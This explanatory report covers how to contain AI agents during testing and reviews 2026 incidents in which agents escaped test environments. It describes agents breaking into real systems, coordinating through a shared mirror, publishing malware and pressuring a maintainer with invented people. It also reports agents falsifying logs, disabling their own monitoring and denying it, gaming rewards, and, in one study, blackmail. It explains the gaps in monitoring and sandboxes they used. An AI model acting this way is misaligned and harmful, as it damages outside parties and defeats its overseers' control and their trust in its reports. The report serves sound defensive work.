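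Some cloud features, such as a large provider's permission rules, are so complicated that a simulator probably gets details wrong. To test with these, the company can open a separate cloud account that has no link to its main account and holds only invented data, so a deletion there destroys nothing of value. An agent using the account can still incur real charges and send traffic to outside systems, so the account needs its own spending limit and egress rules.

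Testers can put two kinds of false credential in the environment. A placeholder, as in Airlock, lets the agent work normally because the supervisor replaces it with the real key. A decoy gives no access and shows whether the agent reads, copies or tries to use it. In a test of issue 413, the settings file could contain a decoy password. If that password appears in a public comment, the testers know that the agent leaked data from the file, whatever the agent reports in its final message. If they use a new decoy for every run, they can also tell which run the leak came from.

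An invented address in a test environment, such as `harbour-bookings.com`, may already belong to someone, or somebody may register it later. Internet standards reserve a few endings, including `.test`, `.example` and `.invalid`, that nobody can register for public use. A message to an address with one of these endings cannot reach a real recipient, even if the firewall fails.

However, the agent may recognise such a domain ending as a sign of a test. A domain that the company owns but doesn't otherwise use looks more natural, and any stray message goes to the company.

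### From imitated tools to running software

The earliest well-known environments for testing agent safety simulated tools instead of running them. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. When the agent requested a tool call, a second language model read the tool's description and wrote a plausible result. Another model then judged whether the agent had done something risky. Testers could add a tool by describing it, and the agent could not damage real systems.

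ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate the tools an agent calls. It was used to test agents on 144 cases with 36 sets of tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automatic judge. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would have been real failures. A language model that imitates a file system can lose what the agent wrote a few steps earlier, or return a result that the real software would never produce.

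*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) runs actual software instead. Each of its 496 tasks gets a temporary container with its own files, accounts and credentials, plus local DNS, web and mail services. In one task, the user asks for a summary of an email about holidays. The email also contains instructions to read bank credentials from a file and send account statements to a stranger. The environment includes the file and a working imitation of the bank, so the agent can carry out the theft.

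While the agent works, the environment records its tool calls and the resulting processes, file changes and network connections. It deletes the container when the agent finishes. For attacks that need several sessions, such as planting a false note in the agent's memory, the environment keeps the state until the task ends.

The stranger's address in this example is at `gmail.com`, a real mail service. The environment's local mail server is supposed to receive the message, but if the network isolation failed, the statements could reach an uninvolved person. Using an address on a domain that the testers controlled would prevent this.

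The researchers tested 12 models and scored three things separately: whether harm occurred, whether the agent recognised the risk, and whether it completed the legitimate task. The share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 12.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.7% for GLM-4.7-Flash. It also depended heavily on how the attack arrived:

| Source of the risk | Mean share of unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| Hostile text in outside content | 9% |
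| False entries in the agent's memory | 42% |
| Attacks spread over several sessions | 51% |
| Malicious add-ons for the agent | 62% |

A company that tested its agent only against hostile web pages and emails would therefore greatly overestimate the agent's safety. Against hostile outside content, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for safe outcomes but below 25 for recognising the attack. It may have avoided harm for reasons that wouldn't protect it from a different attack.

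Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the runs, including its own, and came first by 14 points. Li and colleagues chose it as the judge after a small internal trial where its scores best matched people's. Bias towards its own runs probably doesn't explain all of such a large lead, but a second judge would have made the ranking more convincing. The tested models were also no longer among the strongest by late 2026.

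Containers suit most of AgentCanary's tasks, but some tasks involve attempts to escape the environment, and 110 use malicious add-ons taken from public collections. A microVM would be the more cautious choice for tests like these.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, publishes tools that let testers make this choice for each task. Its open-source framework Inspect runs the test program, the calls to the model and the scoring outside the sandbox and sends only the tool commands inside, so the model key never needs to enter the sandbox. Inspect has built-in support for Docker containers, and if a tester supplies no configuration, the container has no network access. Extensions run the same tests on Kubernetes clusters or in full virtual machines.

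In 2025 AISI added a way to classify tests by the agent's tools and by how isolated it is from the host and the network. A test in which the agent only answers questions needs no sandbox, while one that involves hacking may need a virtual machine without internet access. The program outside the sandbox still has to read the output of the agent's commands, so it must treat that output as untrusted.

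### Realism against containment

Almost every containment measure removes something the agent would have in real use. If the booking company blocks outbound network access, it can't find out whether its agent would install a malicious package published that morning. It also can't find mistakes in the real tracker's permissions by testing with a simulated one.

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for how much a test can support. For a deployment claim D, let Rel(D) be the set of properties the claim can't do without, such as containment or realistic timing, and let e(d) be the strength of the evidence for property d, graded absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim gets the grade

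L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

A safety claim can be graded no higher than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. This rule has been applied to agents tested on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools. Such a test can provide strong evidence about what the agent did, and others can repeat it. But it provides no evidence that permission checks would work on real accounts, so the claim that the agent is safe with real accounts is graded "absent", however many times the test is run.

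The rule is deliberately strict, but testers assign the grades using their own judgement. They also decide which properties are necessary, so a company eager to deploy could leave out an inconvenient one. Still, the rule prevents the common mistake of letting many successful runs make up for something the test never examined.

Unlike ordinary software, an agent may behave differently when there are signs of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Both the model and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chatbots.

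In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the comparison doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the better behaviour. But a company could badly underestimate the risk if the model treated the situation as a test in most of the runs it saw.

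Careless details make it easy for an agent to recognise a test. In AgentCanary's published example, the bank customer is `user_12345` and the password is `secure_password-123`. Testers can use believable names, data as long and messy as real data, and reports modelled on real ones. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. A large difference means the test scores are a poor guide to real use, but a small one is less informative because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

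Making a test environment more realistic is dangerous if testers do it by connecting the environment to real systems, as several tests in 2026 showed. It is safer to fill a closed environment with realistic contents, then relax one restriction at a time. Singh and colleagues want testers to state at each step which new assumption they are testing and which controls they have added.

### A specification for the maintenance agent

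The booking company can't buy hardware for Airlock's design yet, but it can copy the arrangement with ordinary machines. The numbers below are suggestions for a small company.

| Component | Specification |
|---|---|
| Agent's commands | A new microVM for each run, on a physical machine that runs nothing else; no administrator rights |
| Integration code and supervisor | A second physical machine, with a different management account and a separately written configuration |
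| Model access | A key used only for tests, stored on the second machine, with a cap of $100 a day; a fixed model version |
| Network | The microVM can reach only the supervisor and the services inside; the supervisor can reach only the model provider and the log store |
| Packages | A mirror filled before the test, read-only, with no connection to public registries |
| Tracker, repository and mail | Simulated services that start from a saved state containing issues 412 and 413 |
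| Cloud storage | A simulator at first; later a dedicated account with a $20 daily limit and credentials that expire after an hour |
| Pipeline and staging system | Copies in their own microVMs, because they run code that the agent wrote |
| Credentials | Placeholders for services the agent needs; decoys, new for each run, in the settings file and environment variables |
| Names and data | Invented customers and bookings; addresses on an unused domain that the company owns |
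| Records | Model replies, tool calls, processes, file changes, connections and name lookups, sent to a store that only accepts new entries |
| Stop | A limit of 60 minutes per run, and a switch that cuts the microVM's power and network without going through the supervisor |
| Remaining risk | Unknown hypervisor flaws, differences between simulated and real services, and an agent that recognises the test |

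Each campaign then follows the same order:

1. The testers load the saved state, create the decoys and record the version and checksum of every component.
2. From inside the microVM, they try to open a harmless page that the company has put on the public internet. The attempt has to fail, and the failure has to appear in the log. Otherwise they cancel the campaign.
3. They have the agent fix issue 412. If it can't repair an ordinary fault in this environment, its failure to leak anything later may only mean that its tools don't work.
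4. They run issue 413 and differently worded versions of it, each in a new microVM.
5. They compare the final state with the saved one and search every comment, email, code change and attempted connection for the decoys. They don't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.
6. During one run, they use the stop switch and measure how long the agent's connections stay open.
7. They destroy the microVMs, revoke the run's credentials and rebuild the services from the saved state.

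If the agent leaks no decoy in 300 independent runs of one version of issue 413, the company can be about 95% confident that the true leak rate for that version in that environment is below 1%. A different hostile report may succeed more often.

After a successful campaign, the company could replace the storage simulator with the dedicated cloud account and keep everything else the same. Any new failure would then probably come from the cloud permissions or from how the agent uses them. The company could then run a trial on the real staging system, with a developer choosing the reports, watching each run and approving every deployment.

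## Test environments that let agents reach real systems in 2026

The specification above assumes that nothing in the test environment can reach a real system. In 2026 that assumption proved false at organisations with far more experience testing agents than the booking company. Most of the tests measured how well models can attack computers, so the testers had set tasks that required an attack and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

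Anthropic published a report on its own cases, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, and OpenAI and AISI published reports on theirs in August. Two later cases are known mainly from the press. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) covers a second incident at OpenAI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post, relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer on a test by the research company Trajectory Labs.

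| Case | Intended boundary | Actual boundary | Detection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | No direct internet access; packages from an internal mirror | Agents could reach the internet and each other through the mirror | Alerts from 27 June; OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Break-in at Hugging Face; damage to OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic, April to July | A supplier's simulated network without internet access | Live internet access | Review of old records from 23 July | Break-ins at three organisations |
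| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Agents kept away from AISI's systems; internet open on purpose | As intended | Alert about outgoing data on 28 July | 19 unsanctioned actions; no resulting harm found |
| OpenAI, 20 September | No internet access | Name lookups could leave the environment | Alert within 12 minutes; run stopped about two and a half hours later | Questions sent to a public chatbot |
| Trajectory Labs, October | After a first incident, a local copy of the target website | The real website was still reachable | The website's owner noticed | Attempts to get confidential data |

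### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Each agent had its own container with no direct internet access. Agents could download packages from an internal mirror, and many of them shared a credential for the mirror.

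The mirror, which OpenAI had treated as a source of packages, could also fetch things from the internet on an agent's behalf, and it had flaws that its maker, JFrog, didn't know about. The agents could also leave each other messages on the mirror without exploiting any flaws, because they could all write to it with the shared credential. OpenAI had treated them as isolated from each other. On 12 May, one agent left a message asking whether anyone else had a missing file it needed. By 26 May, agents had used the mirror to reach the internet.

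OpenAI had several chances to stop this before and after the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
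| 4 and 5 July | The mirror failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known flaw; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool reported unusual requests from accounts belonging to the mirror | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

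The response on 5 July was reasonable for an ordinary software flaw. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed, and later used another previously unknown flaw in the same mirror.

From 10 to 13 July, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face passwords and tokens that other people had left in public places, to run code on 41 of its production machines. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access on several clusters. They also misused an account at another service and a user's application on the cloud platform Modal.

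OpenAI's monitoring did not identify the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. That attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. The alert of 19 July came from a different attack, on OpenAI's own research systems, in which agents read 956 stored secrets. Responders connected the two because credentials they found in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

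### The outside review

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), confirms the main outline. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

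Few agents found the board, but over 90% of the 533 already active on it when the attack began soon joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they went ahead because they expected it to help the group.

OpenAI writes in its report that the agents were looking for solutions online, but according to the review by Wijk and colleagues, they mostly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If the review is right, keeping the benchmark's answers off the internet wouldn't have removed the reason for the attack.

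The two reports also seem to conflict on falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reviewers found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and couldn't rule out having missed more.

The review had limited independence. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove any non-public information, although the reviewers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The reviewers didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs. They also had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

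### Internet access that the testers didn't know about

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its past tests for similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. These six runs made up three incidents, all involving test environments from Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks for such tests.

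The model had to find a hidden piece of data on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it had live access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Neither company noticed until the review, and nobody at either was watching the logs during the tests.

The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website's address, which can happen when an invented address has not been reserved. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model worked out in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

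In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

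The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to how often models attack real systems when they can reach them, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had live access. The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest dates from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected anything.

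Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reports that models being tested for OpenAI and Meta also ran in Irregular environments with real internet connections. This is a press account, not a statement by either company, so it deserves less weight than Anthropic's report. If it is correct, one supplier's mistake affected three developers, much as a compromised package affects everyone who installs it.

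### Internet access that was open by design

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. No boundary had failed, because AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would.

In the worst incident, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

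AISI's monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted open access for this kind of test when models were weaker, and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. Its mistaken assumption was about what a model would do with the access, so testing the firewall would not have revealed it.

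The October case involved a Google model, but Google didn't run the test. AndreyEx writes that Trajectory Labs asked agents using Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to mathematics problems that don't exist, and told them never to give up. About 40 agents then began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark the problems supposedly came from. Epoch AI set up a decoy service and a way for agents to contact its staff, and in three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the test to a local copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Epoch AI couldn't independently confirm which model the agents used.

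### Weighing the explanations

Misconfiguration explains the open path in Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September incident, but not the one at AISI. It explains less about OpenAI's July incident, where the mirror worked much as planned until agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

Agents with the same access to real systems can also behave differently. AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 10 runs that went out of bounds involved Mythos 5 and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The real gap is probably smaller, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left. But AISI gave both models the same kind of access, so the difference has to come from the models or from chance.

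Anthropic argues that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had misled the models. This explanation fits the research model, which stopped, better than it fits Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system carried on because they took it to be part of the exercise, but it reports this reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs. It also notes that its newest model behaved best, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

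OpenAI has more direct evidence that training contributed. In one training task, an agent had to give a post a particular update time, but its tools could not set one. The agent gained administrator rights in its environment, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model. Sharing data with other agents without permission also rose sharply. The model had apparently learned that finding a workaround for a missing tool could earn a reward.

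Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this set. For a single task, that works out as

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Not all of this is due to impossibility. An agent with an unsolved task keeps working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Some of the 198 tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible.

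Many of these agents seem to have started searching for another way to complete their task because it was blocked, though a blocked task wasn't necessary. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when the model couldn't reach its simulated target, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw out-of-bounds actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed, and Mythos 5 published its package after spotting an opportunity in a document.

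Slow responses contributed more to the size of the damage than to its origin. If OpenAI had paused the tests from 27 June until it understood the message board, the July attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have happened. Anthropic might have ended its problem in April if it had checked the logs even once a week.

These explanations can all be true, and it would be a mistake to address only the one that is easiest to fix. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Better model behavior alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because even the best-behaved model in these reports broke into a company before it stopped.

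### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI says its customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and integration code that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI made this measurement itself and calls the experiments preliminary. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one part of its report and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. The report also gives no absolute rates. A 100-fold fall could be from 50% to 0.5%, which would leave about 100 compromises in 20,000 runs, or from 1% to 0.01%, which would leave about two.

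If the effect is real, much of the behaviour depends on what the agent has been told. Testers who remove the filters could then still tell the agent which systems are off limits, since this needn't hide how skilled the model is. Anthropic likewise thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made the scope clear. But agents can also break written rules, as happened in the PocketOS deletion.

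### Changes, and whether they held

OpenAI removed the package mirror from its research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in microVMs behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It began regularly using its own models to attack the environment, and started building tools to shut down every run of a given test at once. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning were to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. OpenAI also stopped all work with the research model on 25 July and, according to Kahn, paused training for two weeks.

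OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff let the run continue.

On 20 September, after the changes, an agent training on an information-search task sent questions to a public chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. The environment blocked the agent's ordinary web requests, but neither of the two layers of controls blocked its domain name lookups. OpenAI called this a gap in its network restrictions.

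Detection was much better than in July. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received an alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and that a reviewer began looking at it three minutes later. But the agent kept running for almost two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, nearly five times the 30 minutes in OpenAI's own rule. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports a failed kill switch.

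The known damage was slight because the agent only questioned a chatbot, but there may have been more. Kahn mentions evidence from the research firm Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't commented on this, but it had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July. Some of those affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and some involved agents leaking ChatGPT users' private images.

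OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes training in an "offline world", where models search a stored copy of web pages and have no internet access. This is the saved-pages method on a larger scale. Anthropic also cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, according to Clubic.

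Before restarting training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment, and they succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across isolation boundaries. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these and says it found no route that agents could trivially use undetected by its monitors. Simulated attacks like these must now come before every training run of its most advanced models.

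This is good evidence for testing the boundary, and it shows how many holes were left after the August changes. There is less evidence that the October repairs are sufficient. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organizations hadn't verified this.

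The offline environment also doesn't cover agents that OpenAI's staff use for everyday programming. In early October, two such agents weakened the monitoring of their own work, and one then denied it. OpenAI says both had considered whether to leave the monitoring alone, but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to change it.

Complete isolation may not be practical for a research company. Clubic quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that it would almost require research teams to move into the data centres. OpenAI's staff control the experiments remotely, so some connection to the environment remains.

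### Requirements for a test environment

Each of these requirements addresses a failure in at least one of the cases. A small company can meet most of them without special hardware.

1. Treat every service that agents share as part of the boundary. OpenAI's agents found both the internet and each other through a package mirror. Each run needs its own credentials, and no run should be able to write anything that another can read.
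2. Try to get out before the agent does. Anthropic relied on a supplier's environment without checking it, and OpenAI overlooked name lookups. The booking company's check before each campaign, which tries only a web page, should therefore cover every kind of traffic, and suppliers' environments too.
3. Justify live internet access separately for each test, and watch the run while it happens. AISI kept access open because it had been acceptable with earlier models. It now plans monitoring that can block an action as well as report it.
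4. Describe the environment truthfully and say what is off limits. Anthropic's prompt made real companies look simulated. A clear prompt makes such mistakes less likely, but the network controls have to hold even if the agent ignores it.
5. Check that each task has a permitted solution, and let the agent report that it can't find one. Unsolved tasks dominated the discussion on OpenAI's message board, and AISI's faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible. A time limit helps too, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to go out of bounds the longer they worked.
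6. Stop the run first and investigate afterwards. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the mirror as a message board and let them continue. Whoever wants to continue after such an alert should have to give the reason.
7. Rehearse the shutdown, including the case where nobody answers the alert. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 20 September, but the run continued for hours.
8. After a break-in, attack the repaired environment before using it again. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about on 5 July and resumed two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.
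9. When another organisation reports an intrusion, search the agents' records for its name. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask about its own data. Anthropic found three incidents within two days once it started looking.
10. Keep the records where agents can't alter them, and let outsiders examine them after a serious incident. The METR and Redwood reviewers found false entries in some transcripts and had only six days. METR wants investigations that also trace the behaviour back to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies address them. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full one to take weeks or months.
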